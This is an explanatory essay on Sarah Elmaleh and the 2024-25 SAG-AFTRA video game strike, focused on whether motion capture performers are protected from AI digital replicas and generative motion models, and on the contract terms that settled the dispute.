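# Sarah Elmaleh on who counts as a performer: motion capture and AI in the video game actors' strike

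## Who is Sarah Elmaleh, and why did video game performers strike over AI?

Sarah Elmaleh is an American voice actor and director who chaired the committee that bargained for performers in many of the largest US video games. The dispute was over the Interactive Media Agreement (IMA), the contract that sets their pay and working conditions. Her union, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA), negotiates it with a group of game companies. The union's game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024, and the strike formally ended on 9 July 2025. Before the strike, the two sides had agreed on wages and safety but not on artificial intelligence. They disagreed most about whether AI protection should extend to people who provide a game character's movement but not its voice.

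Elmaleh is herself a video game performer. She voiced Katie in the independent game *Gone Home* and later took parts in big-budget titles including *Gears 5*, *Halo Infinite* and *Hi-Fi Rush*. Her directing credits include *Fortnite* and *Call of Duty*. For the 2019 science-fiction shooter *Anthem*, she performed with her body as well as her voice. She told Kotaku in September 2023 that she had enjoyed the performance capture and had never had so many sessions on a single project.

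Elmaleh chairs the committee as an unpaid volunteer. In March 2024 she told GamesBeat, in *How SAG-AFTRA union views AI and gaming negotiations*, that the committee rules on exceptions requested by individual productions and leads the bargaining over the IMA. The two sides spoke little about AI tools directly. They deliberated separately while lawyers carried proposals between them, and she said she wished she knew more about what the companies wanted to use AI for. She said she was warier of the technology than some of her colleagues, but she still saw it as her task to secure terms under which members who like it could use it. She summarized those terms as transparency, consent and compensation.

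The IMA covers voice actors as well as motion capture and stunt performers, stunt coordinators, singers, dancers, puppeteers and background performers, according to the union's list, which ABC News quoted in *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike*. About 2,600 people worked under the contract when the strike began. It gave them no protection against AI, because the two sides had last negotiated it in 2017 and only extended it in 2020. The 2017 deal followed an earlier strike, which Elmaleh joined, over residuals (payments that continue after a job is done). Ray Rodriguez, SAG-AFTRA's chief contracts officer, told Kotaku that residuals are "irrelevant if you've been replaced by a machine".

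### How recorded movement becomes a game character

Performers in a motion capture session wear a tight Lycra or neoprene suit dotted with markers. Cameras follow the markers, and software turns their paths into a moving skeleton. The work can be punishing. Sarah Parvini (2024) reported in *Video game actor on strike doesn't want his performances to be considered just data* that Noshir Dalal swung a sledgehammer for so many takes that he tore a tendon in his forearm. Other sessions consist of walking, running or holding an object. Animators then retarget the recorded motion, which means fitting it to a character who may be taller than the performer or not human at all.

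Animators know in advance what happens, and in what order, in a cinematic, a scripted scene that the player only watches, but not during play. The performer therefore records many short clips for play, and the game chains them together in response to the player. In the usual arrangement, an animation graph, each clip belongs to a state such as standing, walking or running. A button press or game event triggers a change of state, and the software blends one clip into the next. One such system in the *Assassin's Creed* series may have to manage more than 15,000 animations and 5,000 states, according to *MotionBricks* (Wang, Dionne and colleagues, 2026). A newer technique, motion matching, searches a database of recordings for the frames that best fit the character's current pose and the player's command.

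Both techniques replay movement that somebody performed. In a chart comparing the two sides' proposals in March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) likened the process to sewing a quilt from pieces made beforehand. The union asked for no new consent or payment for this process. It was concerned about generative AI that could make the pieces.

### What generative AI adds

Brian Smith, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained the idea to Parvini in August 2024. A studio can train a generative model on recordings saved from an earlier game, and the model can then produce new movement that follows the same pattern. The studio no longer needs a new recording session for every game and every type of animation.

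Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA have since trained a model, described in *Kimodo* (Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues, 2026), on 700 hours of motion capture from 170 people. The recordings include everyday activities, dancing and videogame combat, and the training sequences last up to ten seconds. The user types a description, such as a person walking forward and then waving. The model starts from random noise, predicts a clean movement, adds some of the noise back and predicts again, repeating this until the motion is coherent. This takes two to five seconds on an older high-end graphics card. An animator can also fix particular poses, draw a path along the ground, or have the model generate the transition between two existing recordings. Before training, the researchers put all the motion data on one standard skeleton of 27 joints. This removed differences in build between the 170 people,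 which presumably makes it harder to trace a generated movement back to any one of them.

Some of the movement data used to train AI models no longer comes from a capture stage. For *HY-Motion 1.0*, Tencent's Hunyuan 3D Digital Human Team (2025) started with 12 million video clips and used software to reconstruct the three-dimensional movement of the people in them. The team added about 500 hours of motion capture and hand-made game animation. After filtering, it had more than 3,000 hours of movement, and it openly released the text-to-motion model trained on this data.

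Kimodo prepares animation in advance, but a game has to respond at once. Wang and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, built MotionBricks for this purpose. It converts each player command into one or more target poses. One neural network predicts how long the character will take to reach them and by what path, a second generates the poses along the way in compressed form, and a decoder turns the result into continuous motion. The cycle restarts whenever the command changes or the supply of upcoming frames runs low. Generating a stretch of movement takes about two milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. The model was trained on roughly 350,000 clips by more than 163 performers. Non-experts can set up a new behaviour in under ten minutes.

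In the union's terms, MotionBricks makes new quilt pieces while the player plays. The evidence for its quality is good but narrow. In a test with 40 viewers, it won 86.5% of its comparisons, but these were against other AI methods, not recorded performers. The team demonstrated it in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine, and says traditional techniques still dominate real-time animation. Unusual movements are a weak point. For example, the training data had only one clip of someone vaulting at a height of half a metre.

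Much of the training data for these models still comes from performers in motion capture suits. The models give studios less reason to hire the same performer twice, which is close to what Elmaleh feared before the strike. She told ABC News, "They do not have to call us back."

### Replica, synthetic performance and ordinary editing

When an animator speeds up a stunt performer's recorded sword stroke, smooths out a wobble or fits the movement to an ogre's body, the animator is editing. The negotiators called such work "Processing Practices" and agreed that it needed no consent. SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, a contract that let producers keep hiring during the strike, lists noise reduction, pitch, timing, layering and a few similar adjustments, most of them familiar from sound editing. By March 2025 the union and the companies had tentatively agreed on a longer list,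 which SAG-AFTRA published. It added stitching, retargeting, animation clean-up and character rigging, which is building the joints and controls that animators use to move a figure. The union had thus agreed that much of the daily handling of recorded movement needed no consent.

A studio might instead build a model of that one performer, called a digital replica, and have it produce strokes the performer never recorded. The interim contract defines a digital replica broadly, as a digital version of a performance, on or off camera, that can independently generate material the performer did not record. The companies in the main negotiation wanted a narrower definition that required, among other things, that the output be identifiable as the performer.

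A system like Kimodo could also generate the stroke from what it learned from many people, without representing any one of them in particular, which would make it a synthetic performance. The performer's claim is much weaker here, even under the union's own interim terms. A producer who wants to replace human work this way has to notify the union. The producer needs a performer's consent, and has to pay them at least scale (the contract minimum), only if someone prompts the system with the performer's name or the name of a character uniquely associated with them.

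The line between these categories is not always clear. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), both sides defined generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. They also agreed to exclude "traditional AI" programmed for specific functions "such as character animation". MotionBricks learns from data, so it seems to fit the definition, but its function is to animate characters. A company and the union could read the exclusion differently, and a movement performer's rights might depend on which reading was correct.

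### From the first talks to ratification

Bargaining began in October 2022, shortly before the old contract was due to expire on 7 November, and the two sides extended the contract day by day during the talks. A year later they still disagreed about pay as well as AI: the union wanted an 11% rise for the first year and the companies had offered 5%. On 24 September 2023 the members authorised a strike, with 98.32% in favour, and the union ended the extension the next day. The vote allowed the union's leadership to call a strike but did not require it to, and the leadership waited ten months before calling one.

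In that time the negotiators settled nearly everything except AI, which Elmaleh was already describing as the final sticking point when she spoke to GamesBeat in March 2024. When the strike began in July, the companies' spokesperson, Audrey Cooling, said in a statement carried by PocketGamer.biz that they had found common ground on 24 of 25 proposals. The union's own announcement, *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*, also acknowledged agreement on many issues. The count makes the remaining gap look smaller than it was, because the outstanding item was a whole body of rules on definitions, consent and payment. The union's comparison of the AI terms in May 2025 ran to 17 pages.

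Cooling expressed disappointment that the union had walked away so close to a deal, and said the companies' offer already contained meaningful AI protections. Elmaleh called that offer "partially but dangerously incomplete" at the strike press conference, TheWrap reported. The strike was against a bargaining group of ten companies, including Activision, Electronic Arts, Disney, Take-Two and Warner Bros. Games. Some work continued, because producers could still hire union performers by signing an interim or independent contract with AI terms. By early September 2024, the union counted 80 games under such agreements.

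The negotiators met in person in October 2024 for the first time in almost a year but failed to reach a deal. In March 2025 the union still described the sides as "frustratingly far apart" on AI. The companies presented what they called their best, last and final offer in May, and a tentative agreement followed on 9 June. The union suspended the strike two days later. On 9 July the members ratified the contract by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to TRT World. The contract gave the IMA its first rules on AI.

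## What did the companies offer, and why did the union say it left out movement performers?

Audrey Cooling, the companies' spokesperson, said throughout the summer of 2024 that the offer protected everyone working under the contract. As the strike began, LAist's *Video game performers strike over AI* quoted her as saying that the AI terms included "requiring consent and fair compensation to all performers working under the IMA". Three weeks later she told Parvini that the companies had proposed the same for "anyone employed under" the contract if a game used "an AI reproduction or digital replica of their performance". She also said the companies had to be able to keep using the most advanced technology.

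The offer raised minimum pay by 7% immediately and another 7.64% in November. The interim contract that SAG-AFTRA offered to other producers had the same two raises, so the sides no longer disagreed about pay rates. They still disagreed about AI, including how the offer compared with other contracts. In Michigan Public's *AI is changing video games*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, Cooling called the protections "entirely consistent with or better than other entertainment industry agreements" the union had signed. Zeke Alton, a voice actor on the union's negotiating committee, had told reporters in July that the offer was "a lot less than what we've achieved in any other contract".

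Most of the public detail about the offer comes from the union. The fullest account is SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals on Artificial Intelligence*, a four-page chart from the summer of 2024. In a covering letter, SAG-AFTRA asked members to share the chart on social media and pressure the employers, so it was campaign material. The chart quotes a few phrases of the companies' proposal but mostly paraphrases it, with the union's objections mixed in.

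Even so, the chart supports part of what Cooling said. A company had to obtain a performer's consent to make a digital replica. For voices, the two sides had the same minimum payment, one fee for every 300 lines. For on-camera work, which in this contract includes motion capture and stunts, the company had to estimate how many sessions the performer would have needed and pay at least scale for each. The union instead wanted at least one larger fee per game. The companies' formula could have paid more for a heavily used replica, and by March 2025 the union had adopted a version of it in its own proposal. The offer therefore covered replicas of some physical work, and the dispute was over which work qualified.

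Several exceptions applied to both voice and movement. Studios needed consent and owed payment only for replicas in the commercially released game, so they could use replicas in placeholder scenes, trailers and beta versions without either. During a strike, they could keep using replicas in games already in production when the union gave notice to end the contract. The contract would have given no replica rights to performers who earned more than five times scale. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Cooling's reference to "all performers", although the companies may have assumed that highly paid performers could negotiate their own terms.

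### A zombie soldier and the three conditions

Andi Norris, a stunt and movement performer, sat on the union's negotiating committee. At the press conference announcing the strike, she gave an example of her work: "I am a zombie, I am a soldier, I am a zombie soldier" (Parvini, 2024, *Hollywood video game performers are going on strike because they worry studios*).

Suppose a studio records Norris lurching across a capture stage as a zombie soldier, then uses the recordings to build a model that produces an attack she never performed. Under the union's proposal, the model would have counted as a digital replica because it could generate new performance. According to the union's chart, the companies added three conditions, and the studio would have had to get Norris's consent and pay her only if the model met all of them.

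The new performance had to be "readily identifiable and attributable to that performer". A player would see a rotting soldier with none of Norris's facial features. Norris said the offer excluded anything that did not "look and sound identical" to her. That overstates the quoted wording, since people can be identified from much less than an identical copy, and a colleague might recognize the way she moves. The phrase does not specify who has to make the identification or what evidence counts. The studio's own records would show that Norris had done the work, and the union later proposed using such records as proof, as it said its animation contract already did. In its letter to members, SAG-AFTRA said the test excluded nearly all movement work and most voice work, including character voices and "efforts", the grunts and screams of a fight, so an actor who growled for the zombie could have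 lost protection along with Norris.

The protection also required a one-to-one match between a performance and a character. If another actor voiced the zombie, or a second stunt performer did its falls, the condition would not be met, and game characters commonly combine several people's work. The company did not have to tell actors that it would blend their voices with others', so they might not know that they had lost their protection. Read strictly, the condition could also fail when one person's work was used for several characters. Norris once played every character in a restaurant, according to LAist's *As the video game strike drags into the fall, here's why AI*, and a studio could give her zombie walk to a whole platoon. The union's chart does not cover that case.

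Finally, the company had to regard Norris as a performer. The union reported that the employers had "stated explicitly" that they did not believe movement work qualified as performance. If a studio took that view of the zombie soldier, it would not matter how recognizable she was or how many people had contributed to the character.

Cooling's promise and the union's complaint could therefore both be true. She promised that companies would get performers' consent and pay them when using their digital replicas. If Norris is not a performer, or the model built from her movement is not a digital replica, the studio can use it without asking her and still keep the promise. The phrase "anyone employed under" the contract has the same limit, because a company that considers movement work outside the contract can hire people for it on other terms. This explains why SAG-AFTRA complained in its strike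 announcement that the employers refused to "plainly affirm, in clear and enforceable language", that they would protect all performers. Cooling's statements were plain enough, but a performer with a grievance would have to rely on the contract's definitions.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three conditions than for others. The union quoted the companies' words on identifiability and paraphrased the one-to-one condition. For the claim about who counts as a performer, it relied on its own account of what the employers had told its negotiators. The companies' revised contract language, which SAG-AFTRA printed in March 2025, referred to "covered" performances but contained no statement that movement was not performance. The union again attributed that view to what the employers had said.

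### Did the companies call movement "data"?

At the July press conference, Ray Rodriguez, the union's chief contracts officer, said the industry had told the union "point blank" that companies "do not necessarily consider everyone who is rendering movement performance to be a performer" under the contract. He said they were treating some physical performances as "data". Norris also said in KCRW's *Video game performers are on strike* that the companies held that some performances, "specifically for movement", were "just data". She told NPR that the companies wanted to avoid paying movement performers at the same rate as others. The motion capture actor Noshir Dalal told Parvini that he took the description personally, though he had only heard about it.

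Rodriguez's "not necessarily" and Norris's "some" mean the companies may have accepted part of this work as performance. In its letter to members, the union dropped these qualifications and wrote that the employers "claim movement performers are not really performers, but rather data". The milder version fits the other evidence better, because the companies had offered a formula for paying on-camera performers for their replicas. That offer would make little sense if they thought no physical work could be performance.

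NPR came closest to explaining which performers the companies' proposal covered. According to Michigan Public, the proposal included "performance capture", such as recordings of voice and face performers, but not "motion capture" by body doubles and other movement performers. On that reading, it excludes Norris's zombie soldier if the studio recorded only her body, but might cover the role if the same session captured her face and voice. The report did not quote a company making this distinction. In a broadcast on the dispute, del Barco (2024) attributed the claim that the offer excluded body movement to Jasiri Booker, a striking performer whose parkour animates a version of Spider-Man.

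The meaning of "performance capture" was also unsettled. In its spring 2024 magazine, SAG-AFTRA named performance capture, along with stunts, as the work the companies wanted to leave out. The union used the term for recording an actor's movements, so the two sides could have agreed that the contract covered "performance capture" while meaning different things by it. Norris rejected the distinction between motion and performance, asking NPR, "if all you were capturing is motion, then why are you hiring a performer?" Elmaleh similarly told LAist that someone who has to fall like a soldier or run like a civilian is embodying a specific character, which is "obviously performance".

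Cooling neither confirmed nor denied the "data" remark in the statements that these outlets published. Before the strike, ABC News reported the union's claim that the companies would protect voice actors but not stunt and motion capture performers, and included an emailed statement from her about the progress of the talks. In the sixth week of the strike, LAist asked her specific questions about the union's claims. She did not answer them and repeated by email that the companies would have to seek prior consent and pay fairly to use "a digital replica of an actor". She did not specify whether "actor" included someone like Norris. Her silence is weak evidence either way, since the companies may have preferred not to argue over contract wording in the press.

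The two sides' drafts are better evidence that they disagreed about coverage. The companies' proposal of March 2025 contained a sentence reserving each side's position on "the scope of mandatory coverage", meaning the work a company must place under the IMA. By May the union had tentatively agreed to that sentence, according to SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025). Negotiators have little reason to reserve their positions on something they agree about. The sentence supports Rodriguez's account of a dispute over coverage, though it doesn't mention movement or data.

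Calling a recording "data" also doesn't settle what the company owes the person in it. Alberto Menache, co-founder of NPCx, which develops AI tools for capturing human motion, told NPR that training an AI takes "data from people". He said his company gets their permission, and that people whose movement trains a system should get a share of what it earns. Menache, who has worked with Electronic Arts, one of the companies in the talks, could therefore use the word and still agree with the strikers about consent and pay. For Norris, the companies' reported position was damaging because it implied that her work was data and therefore not performance.

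### Who was a performer under the existing contract?

In March 2025 the union proposed to define performers as people who "speak, act, sing, move or in any other manner perform" in material for games. It said its additions were clarifications and did not change its long-standing position on coverage.

The older wording appears in the 2011–2014 contract of AFTRA, the broadcast performers' union that merged with the Screen Actors Guild in 2012. That contract defined performers as people who "speak, act, sing, or in any other manner perform", and continued "whether on or off-camera as talent". The union's version added the word "move" and left out the phrase about talent. SAG-AFTRA's summary of the 2017 contract changes, *2017 Interactive Media (Video Game) Agreement*, lists no amendment to the definition, so the old wording was presumably still in force when the strike began.

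Both sides could find support in the 2011 contract. It lists stunt performers, dancers and puppeteers among its "Principal Performers", so it clearly covered some people whose work is physical. It also applied to material recorded on videotape or by any other method except motion picture film, so it is hard to argue that using markers and sensors put a session outside the contract. Coverage is less clear for someone who spends a day walking, crouching and falling for an animation library. That person has to come under "in any other manner perform", which is circular, because the question is whether the work is performance. A company could also argue that someone who supplies reference movement is not there "as talent". The new text, which listed "move" and dropped "as talent", would have weakened both arguments and made the union's position much easier to enforce, even if that position had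 not changed.

The union had also defended the same reading in an undated statement, which said that performance capture "IS" covered work and asked members to report companies that refused to treat it as such on union games. The statement quoted the old definition but stopped just before "as talent".

The union also put its interpretation into contracts for other producers. SAG-AFTRA's (2024) agreement for games first scripted in a foreign language had the parties "affirm the preexisting interpretation" that "Performer" includes both motion capture and performance capture. Naming both closed the gap that NPR had described. SAG-AFTRA's *For Members*, a set of answers to questions about the strike, listed "codifying the union's position that performance capture is covered" among the benefits of the interim contract. Producers who signed these contracts accepted the union's interpretation,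 but the contracts did not bind Activision, Electronic Arts or the other companies in the main talks.

### Generative AI without a replica

A broader definition of "performer" would not by itself have protected Norris from a system that generates movement without replicating a particular person. According to the union's chart, the 2024 offer treated voice and movement very differently for such systems. A company would need a performer's consent, and would have to pay at least scale, before using that person's name to prompt a generative system for a synthetic voice. If it intended to put a synthetic voice in a released game, it would also have to notify the union and bargain over any appropriate considerations.

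The offer contained no generative AI protections for on-camera performance. A studio could have entered Norris's name as a prompt and used the resulting movement without asking or paying her. The offer would also have let studios prompt with the name of a character uniquely associated with a performer, for voice as well as movement. The union wanted consent and at least scale pay in all these cases. It also asked for a report, within 90 days of a game's completion, identifying every character whose voice or visual representation came from generative AI.

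Yet a ban on using names without consent would probably have done little for Norris. A prompt for a zombie soldier lunging forward doesn't include a performer's name, so even the union's terms did not require consent for it. The union would have learned from the report that the zombie was AI-generated, but not whose movement was in the training data.

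## Why does Elmaleh say every performer must be covered?

Elmaleh bases her argument on what a company does with a performance, whatever technology it uses. When GamesBeat asked her how a contract could keep up with new AI tools, she said she focused on "the verb of creating material that derives from an actor without the actor present". A company that does this owes the actor information, a choice and payment. According to SAG-AFTRA, she said at the strike press conference that these duties applied "regardless of the generative A.I. system in use".

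Under her test, a studio that uses Noshir Dalal's recorded sledgehammer blows to make a new one while he is at home has done the same thing as a studio that makes a new line from a recorded voice, because the test isn't specific to voices or faces. To exclude movement performers, a company would need a reason why the difference between movement and voice affects what it owes them.

Elmaleh bases her case against such a difference on the control performers already have on set. In The Geekiary's *LA Comic Con 2024 interview* (2024), she said they can refuse something that might injure them or that conflicts with their background or identity, and that this is "true for movement just as it is for voice". Seth Allyn Austin, a movement performer interviewed with her, is white and once arrived at a session to find he was playing an entire group from Africa. He said he would have no problem turning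 down such a job. A model built from his recordings could do it without giving him that choice. Elmaleh wanted the contract to preserve performers' control "even when I'm not there".

### How the three conditions fit together

Actors in games rarely see a script in advance. Elmaleh told GamesBeat that they accept this partly because they can still object in the recording booth to a line they would not say. A replica takes away that chance, so the studio has to explain the intended use beforehand. Otherwise the actor gives only "partial" or "misled" consent. By March 2025 the companies had tentatively agreed to disclose some facts before using a replica, such as the game's genre and whether it contained sexual or violent material. SAG-AFTRA noted that this disclosure was optional when a studio hired the actor in person, and said the stricter rule for replicas made up for the actor's "loss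 of agency".

Consent gives an informed performer something to bargain with, because someone who can refuse can also ask for more money or a narrower use. Elmaleh worried that companies would avoid this bargaining by burying permission in a rider, an extra document attached to a performer's contract. Kotaku reported that the union wanted protections its members could not sign away on the day they arrived for work. By March 2025, both sides' drafts barred studios from obtaining consent at the initial hiring to use a performer's replica in other games. The union later conceded an exception for games in a named franchise.

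Elmaleh argued that performers should be paid again because the new material takes its value from the old performance. She said in Aftermath's *As Video Game Industry Goes All-In On AI* (2024) that this value should be "carried through to the end result". A session fee pays for a day's work, but a replica can stand in for the performer on many later days. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, made a related argument in GamesIndustry.biz's *SAG-AFTRA*, a joint interview with Elmaleh eight months after the strike vote. He said performers should not have to enable a company "to use them to compete with themselves for the next job".

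Elmaleh argued that a replica cuts performers off from material that comes from their own bodies unless all three conditions are met. When they are met, she said, it is "more like a prosthetic extension of yourself", an extra arm that does additional work and returns the value to its owner.

She accepted that some performers would want this. Some actors avoid roles with a lot of screaming because it can strain the voice. An actor could play the rest of such a role and leave the screams to what she called a "digital stunt double for vocally stressful work". She loves recording screams and grunts herself, but she did not think her own taste should decide the rule. She also cited a poll by the National Association of Voice Actors in which respondents split almost evenly on whether they were open to the technology.

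The prosthetic comparison works less well for performers who have no replica. If an established actor's replica takes ten small parts, the actor gets the money and ten newcomers may lose a chance to learn the job. Some actors raised this worry with Parvini, pointing out that many of them start by playing background characters. Elmaleh's three conditions don't entitle those newcomers to anything. The newcomers might still benefit indirectly, because a studio that has to pay union scale for a replica's work saves less by not hiring a person.

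### Spider-Man's voice and Spider-Man's body

Elmaleh used Spider-Man to explain to LAist why protection could not assume that each character has only one performer. The actor who voices him may not be a good gymnast, so the studio combines that voice with a stunt performer's movement. She called the result a "composite performance" and said it was very common in games.

Suppose the studio builds one model from the actor's voice and another from the stunt performer's movement, then generates a new scene in which Spider-Man jokes while swinging between buildings. The scene depends on both people, but a rule that protects only a single identifiable performer behind the character would leave out at least one of them. If the studio treats the voice actor as that performer, the stunt performer gets no protection, and the mask makes it hard for the audience to recognize who did the movement. If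 the studio decides that neither person alone is Spider-Man, both lose their protection.

The rule would also reward a studio for adding a second person to a role, since that could remove its obligations to the first. Elmaleh told the news agency AFP that blending performers created "loopholes", and the union used the same word in its 2024 chart to describe the companies' one-to-one condition.

One possible fix is to judge the voice and the movement separately. The drafts of March 2025 partly did this, with one definition for vocal replicas and another for visual ones. The voice actor in the example might then have a reasonable claim, because people can recognize a voice. The stunt performer would still have had trouble under the companies' draft, because its visual definition covered only "scripted cinematic content" and so excluded any swinging the player controls. Dalal told Parvini that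 players spend far more time with the work of movement and stunt performers than with his own scenes, so the limit would have left out the part of the game where their work matters most.

Separate definitions also do not help when a studio merges several people's movement into one model. According to Michigan Public, Jasiri Booker and Austin have both performed as Spider-Man. A studio might train one model on recordings of several such performers. SAG-AFTRA reported that the companies had confirmed in bargaining that their wording required one actor for one character. The union added that "movement performance is almost always blended".

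The union's proposal did not fully cover composite characters either. It required studios to tell performers about blending their voices but not their movements. It restricted using a character's name as an AI prompt only if the character was uniquely associated with one performer. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that this excluded characters played by several people, unless the result was recognizable as one of those performers. A studio could have prompted a generative system for "Spider-Man swinging" without Booker's consent. He would have had a better claim if the studio had built a replica from his recordings.

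### Replicas and training data

Elmaleh argued that performers deserve protection when a company replicates them, even if that company never recorded them. In GamesIndustry.biz she pointed to Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to voice OpenAI's chatbot and then objected that it sounded like her. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Elmaleh said the contract also had to address people prompting an AI system with a performer's name, or with a character the performer was known for, to get a recognizable imitation.

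A further claim is that performers deserve protection even when their recordings help train a system whose output resembles nobody in particular. Elmaleh's best-known remark seems to support this. Before the strike, she told ABC News that performers feared "all of this work translates into grist for the mill that displaces us". Grist is ground until the original grain is unrecognizable, and a model can take work from a performer it does not resemble. She also said companies would not have to tell performers what they had made from the material. But in the article, her remark about the mill follows worries about AI that replicates an actor's voice or likeness, so she may have been thinking mainly of replicas.

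Her general test supports the same conclusion. Everything NVIDIA's Kimodo model generates derives from recordings of 170 people who are not present, so her test, taken literally, would give all 170 a claim.

She did not go that far when GamesBeat asked whether it was acceptable for a model to contain a performer's work if it never reproduced it. She said people could know what source material went into older game systems, but with generative models "we're losing our ability to track what's inside this thing". She said this deserved scrutiny, and left the question of what companies may put into a model to court cases and legislation, which others at the union were following. Crabtree-Ireland told GamesIndustry.biz more bluntly that the dispute was not about "inputs into training data", and that the union was not trying to stop these companies from competing with AI developers that were not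 part of the talks.

The union did seek payment for some AI training on movement. Its March 2025 proposal included a one-time payment that would cover generative AI uses of a recorded session. SAG-AFTRA explained that companies could otherwise build "movement models" from performers' work and stop hiring them. The proposal went beyond replicas but applied only to recordings a company had made under the contract. In May the union wrote that it had "no wish to police the specific inputs of companies". It wanted to protect the particular performers affected by the output.

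Elmaleh therefore gave a reason to worry about training in general but did not make a general right over it part of the bargain.

### Identity or labour?

The companies' identifiability test has a plausible rationale, though they might not put it this way. If nobody can tell which performer a zombie's walk came from, the studio has not impersonated anyone or damaged anyone's reputation. The test also sets a limit, without which anyone who contributed a few seconds of movement might demand a say over everything a model produced.

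Elmaleh's complaint, however, is mostly about labour. In Pocketmags' *Speak up*, a feature from the May 2025 issue of the games magazine *Edge*, she objected to companies profiting from "an imitation of that talent" without permission or proper pay. Andi Norris's zombie is valuable because she moves well, and a studio that imitates her movement saves the cost of hiring her again, whether or not players know her name. A test designed to prevent impersonation does not address her loss of work.

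The union proposed a limit that did not depend on recognizing the performer. Its March 2025 draft also covered a replica if someone could attribute it to a performer "through contracts or other regular business records". Production files could link a day's recordings to the model, so nobody would have to recognize the performer from the zombie's movements. SAG-AFTRA said the alternative left the decision to the employer's subjective opinion. The union's interim contract and its contract for independent games already used a definition without an identifiability test, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024).

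Records work well when a model comes from one person or a few, but badly when it is trained on hundreds, because a list of contributors does not show how much of a particular lunge came from each of them. The union's answer is therefore stronger for replicas, the narrower case Elmaleh bargained for, than for training.

Labour alone also does not explain why performers should have rights that other game workers lack. Animators clean up recorded movement and create more by hand, and a model can learn from their work too. To justify the difference, Elmaleh would have to rely on her other theme, that a performance comes intimately from someone's body and that its use can feel like a violation. That argument is closer to one about identity than one about labour, but it does not require an audience to recognize the performer. Austin could object to what a model made from his movement even if only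 he knew it was his.

SAG-AFTRA gave up attribution by records. It told its members that by May 2025 it had accepted that a replica must be "objectively identifiable" as the performer. The union called this a concession, and it was a large one for people who play creatures and crowds.

### Can companies keep track of recorded movement?

According to the union, the companies said they lost track of performances during development, except for voice work and visual performances in cinematics. This is believable because a large game contains many clips and animators alter them heavily. A studio that does not know whose movement is in a file cannot easily ask that person's permission.

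The union's March 2025 proposal let companies choose how much to track and charged them more for tracking less. A company that kept no records would make a one-time payment of at least five times scale for every session and could then use the material in any game, including for AI. If it recorded which sessions it kept, it would pay five times scale only for those. If it also recorded each use, it could pay per use, such as one scale payment for each old session whose clips went into a new game.

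If a performer works ten sessions, and the studio keeps three and later reuses clips from one of them in a single new game, the three options would cost 50, 15 and 1 times scale. The union described the fivefold sum as total pay, so it may have included the ordinary session fee. Companies with no plans for AI could ask the union to waive part of the payment.

This largely answers the objection about money, although companies could still call the price too high. It protects consent less well, because under the same proposal a company that had made the payment for untracked work could use a performer's name to prompt an AI system for purely visual material without asking again. The union was willing to accept payment in place of consent, one of Elmaleh's three conditions, in a case where the loss would have affected movement performers most.

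SAG-AFTRA also said it had repeatedly asked the companies why they could not base pay for dialogue and cinematics, which they could track, on the amount used, and had received no answer. In May the union accepted the Secondary Performance Payment, an extra fee for reuse in another game, on the condition of proof that it could verify when a company used a performance.

Elmaleh called the union's terms "feasible" when the strike began, and other producers' behaviour gives her some support. During the strike, 49 companies signed interim agreements covering more than 120 games, and she told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that many employers were "more than willing" to provide the protections. Some producers therefore accepted the terms, but a large publisher might still be unable to trace movement through years of old files. Tracking should be easier for new recordings, since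 a studio can label them from the start.

### Games already recombine recorded movement

Elmaleh's test seems to rule out ordinary game animation. Whenever a player makes Spider-Man run, jump and turn, the game produces a sequence from an absent performer's movements, in an order the performer never recorded. Studios have done this for years without asking for new consent, and her principle is too broad if it forbids this.

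The union responded by exempting these techniques, which it had compared to sewing a quilt. Performers had made every piece themselves and had agreed to make it for that game. In its interim contract, SAG-AFTRA stated that the AI section was not intended to "expand or restrict" established editing practices. For replicas that generated new animations during play, the union proposed paying at least scale per game per year for movement, compared with five times scale for voice. SAG-AFTRA reported that the companies offered nothing for this kind of movement.

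The old contract already required a payment, called integration, when a company moved a performance into another game. SAG-AFTRA said the employers thought this meant moving clips, while the union thought it meant moving the performance. Under the employers' reading, a studio that trained a model on an old game's recordings and used only the new output might not have owed the payment, because it may not have moved any clips.

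The exemption prevents Elmaleh's principle from leading to an absurd result, but its wording is very important. The agreed list of editing practices included "stitching" and "extending" but did not specify which tools an animator could use. Joining two of Booker's recorded jumps with a short blend is plainly stitching. Kimodo can generate the movement between two recordings. A studio might call that stitching too, even if the new section lasted several seconds and contained a turn that Booker never made, but on Elmaleh's test it would owe him for the turn.

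## What did the 2025 contract give movement performers?

The 2025 contract requires a company to get a movement performer's consent, and pay at least scale, before using the performer's digital replica. These rules apply only to scripted cinematics, and only if the replica is identifiable as the performer. The contract also created a payment for reusing recorded movement in another game. It gives movement performers little control over AI in gameplay, and the two sides did not settle whether all movement work counts as performance.

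### What changed between March and May 2025

In March 2025 the companies proposed to protect a "Performance Digital Replica", built primarily from one performer's covered work and used in place of that person. The protection would apply only to scripted cinematics, and only if the new performance was "objectively identifiable" as the performer, "including in the role of a character". The last phrase helps people who play creatures, since it suggests that the performer's own face doesn't have to be visible.

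The March proposal protected only work that performers recorded after the contract took effect, so studios could have built replicas from years of stored motion capture without anyone's consent. SAG-AFTRA said this made the AI protection useless. By the union's account, the companies' offer of 30 April extended the replica terms to any work done under the IMA, however old.

On 2 May SAG-AFTRA accepted objective identifiability but still objected to the phrase "in lieu of that Performer". The union reported that the companies had pointed out that they had long created expressive characters without actors. A studio could therefore argue that an animator would otherwise have made the zombie soldier's new attack, so the replica had not replaced Andi Norris. The union also questioned the words "in particular roles", because many game characters have no name.

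The companies' last, best and final offer of 9 May kept both phrases and the cinematics limit. It dropped the March version's requirement that a studio have generated the performance "intentionally" (SAG-AFTRA, *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal*, 2025).

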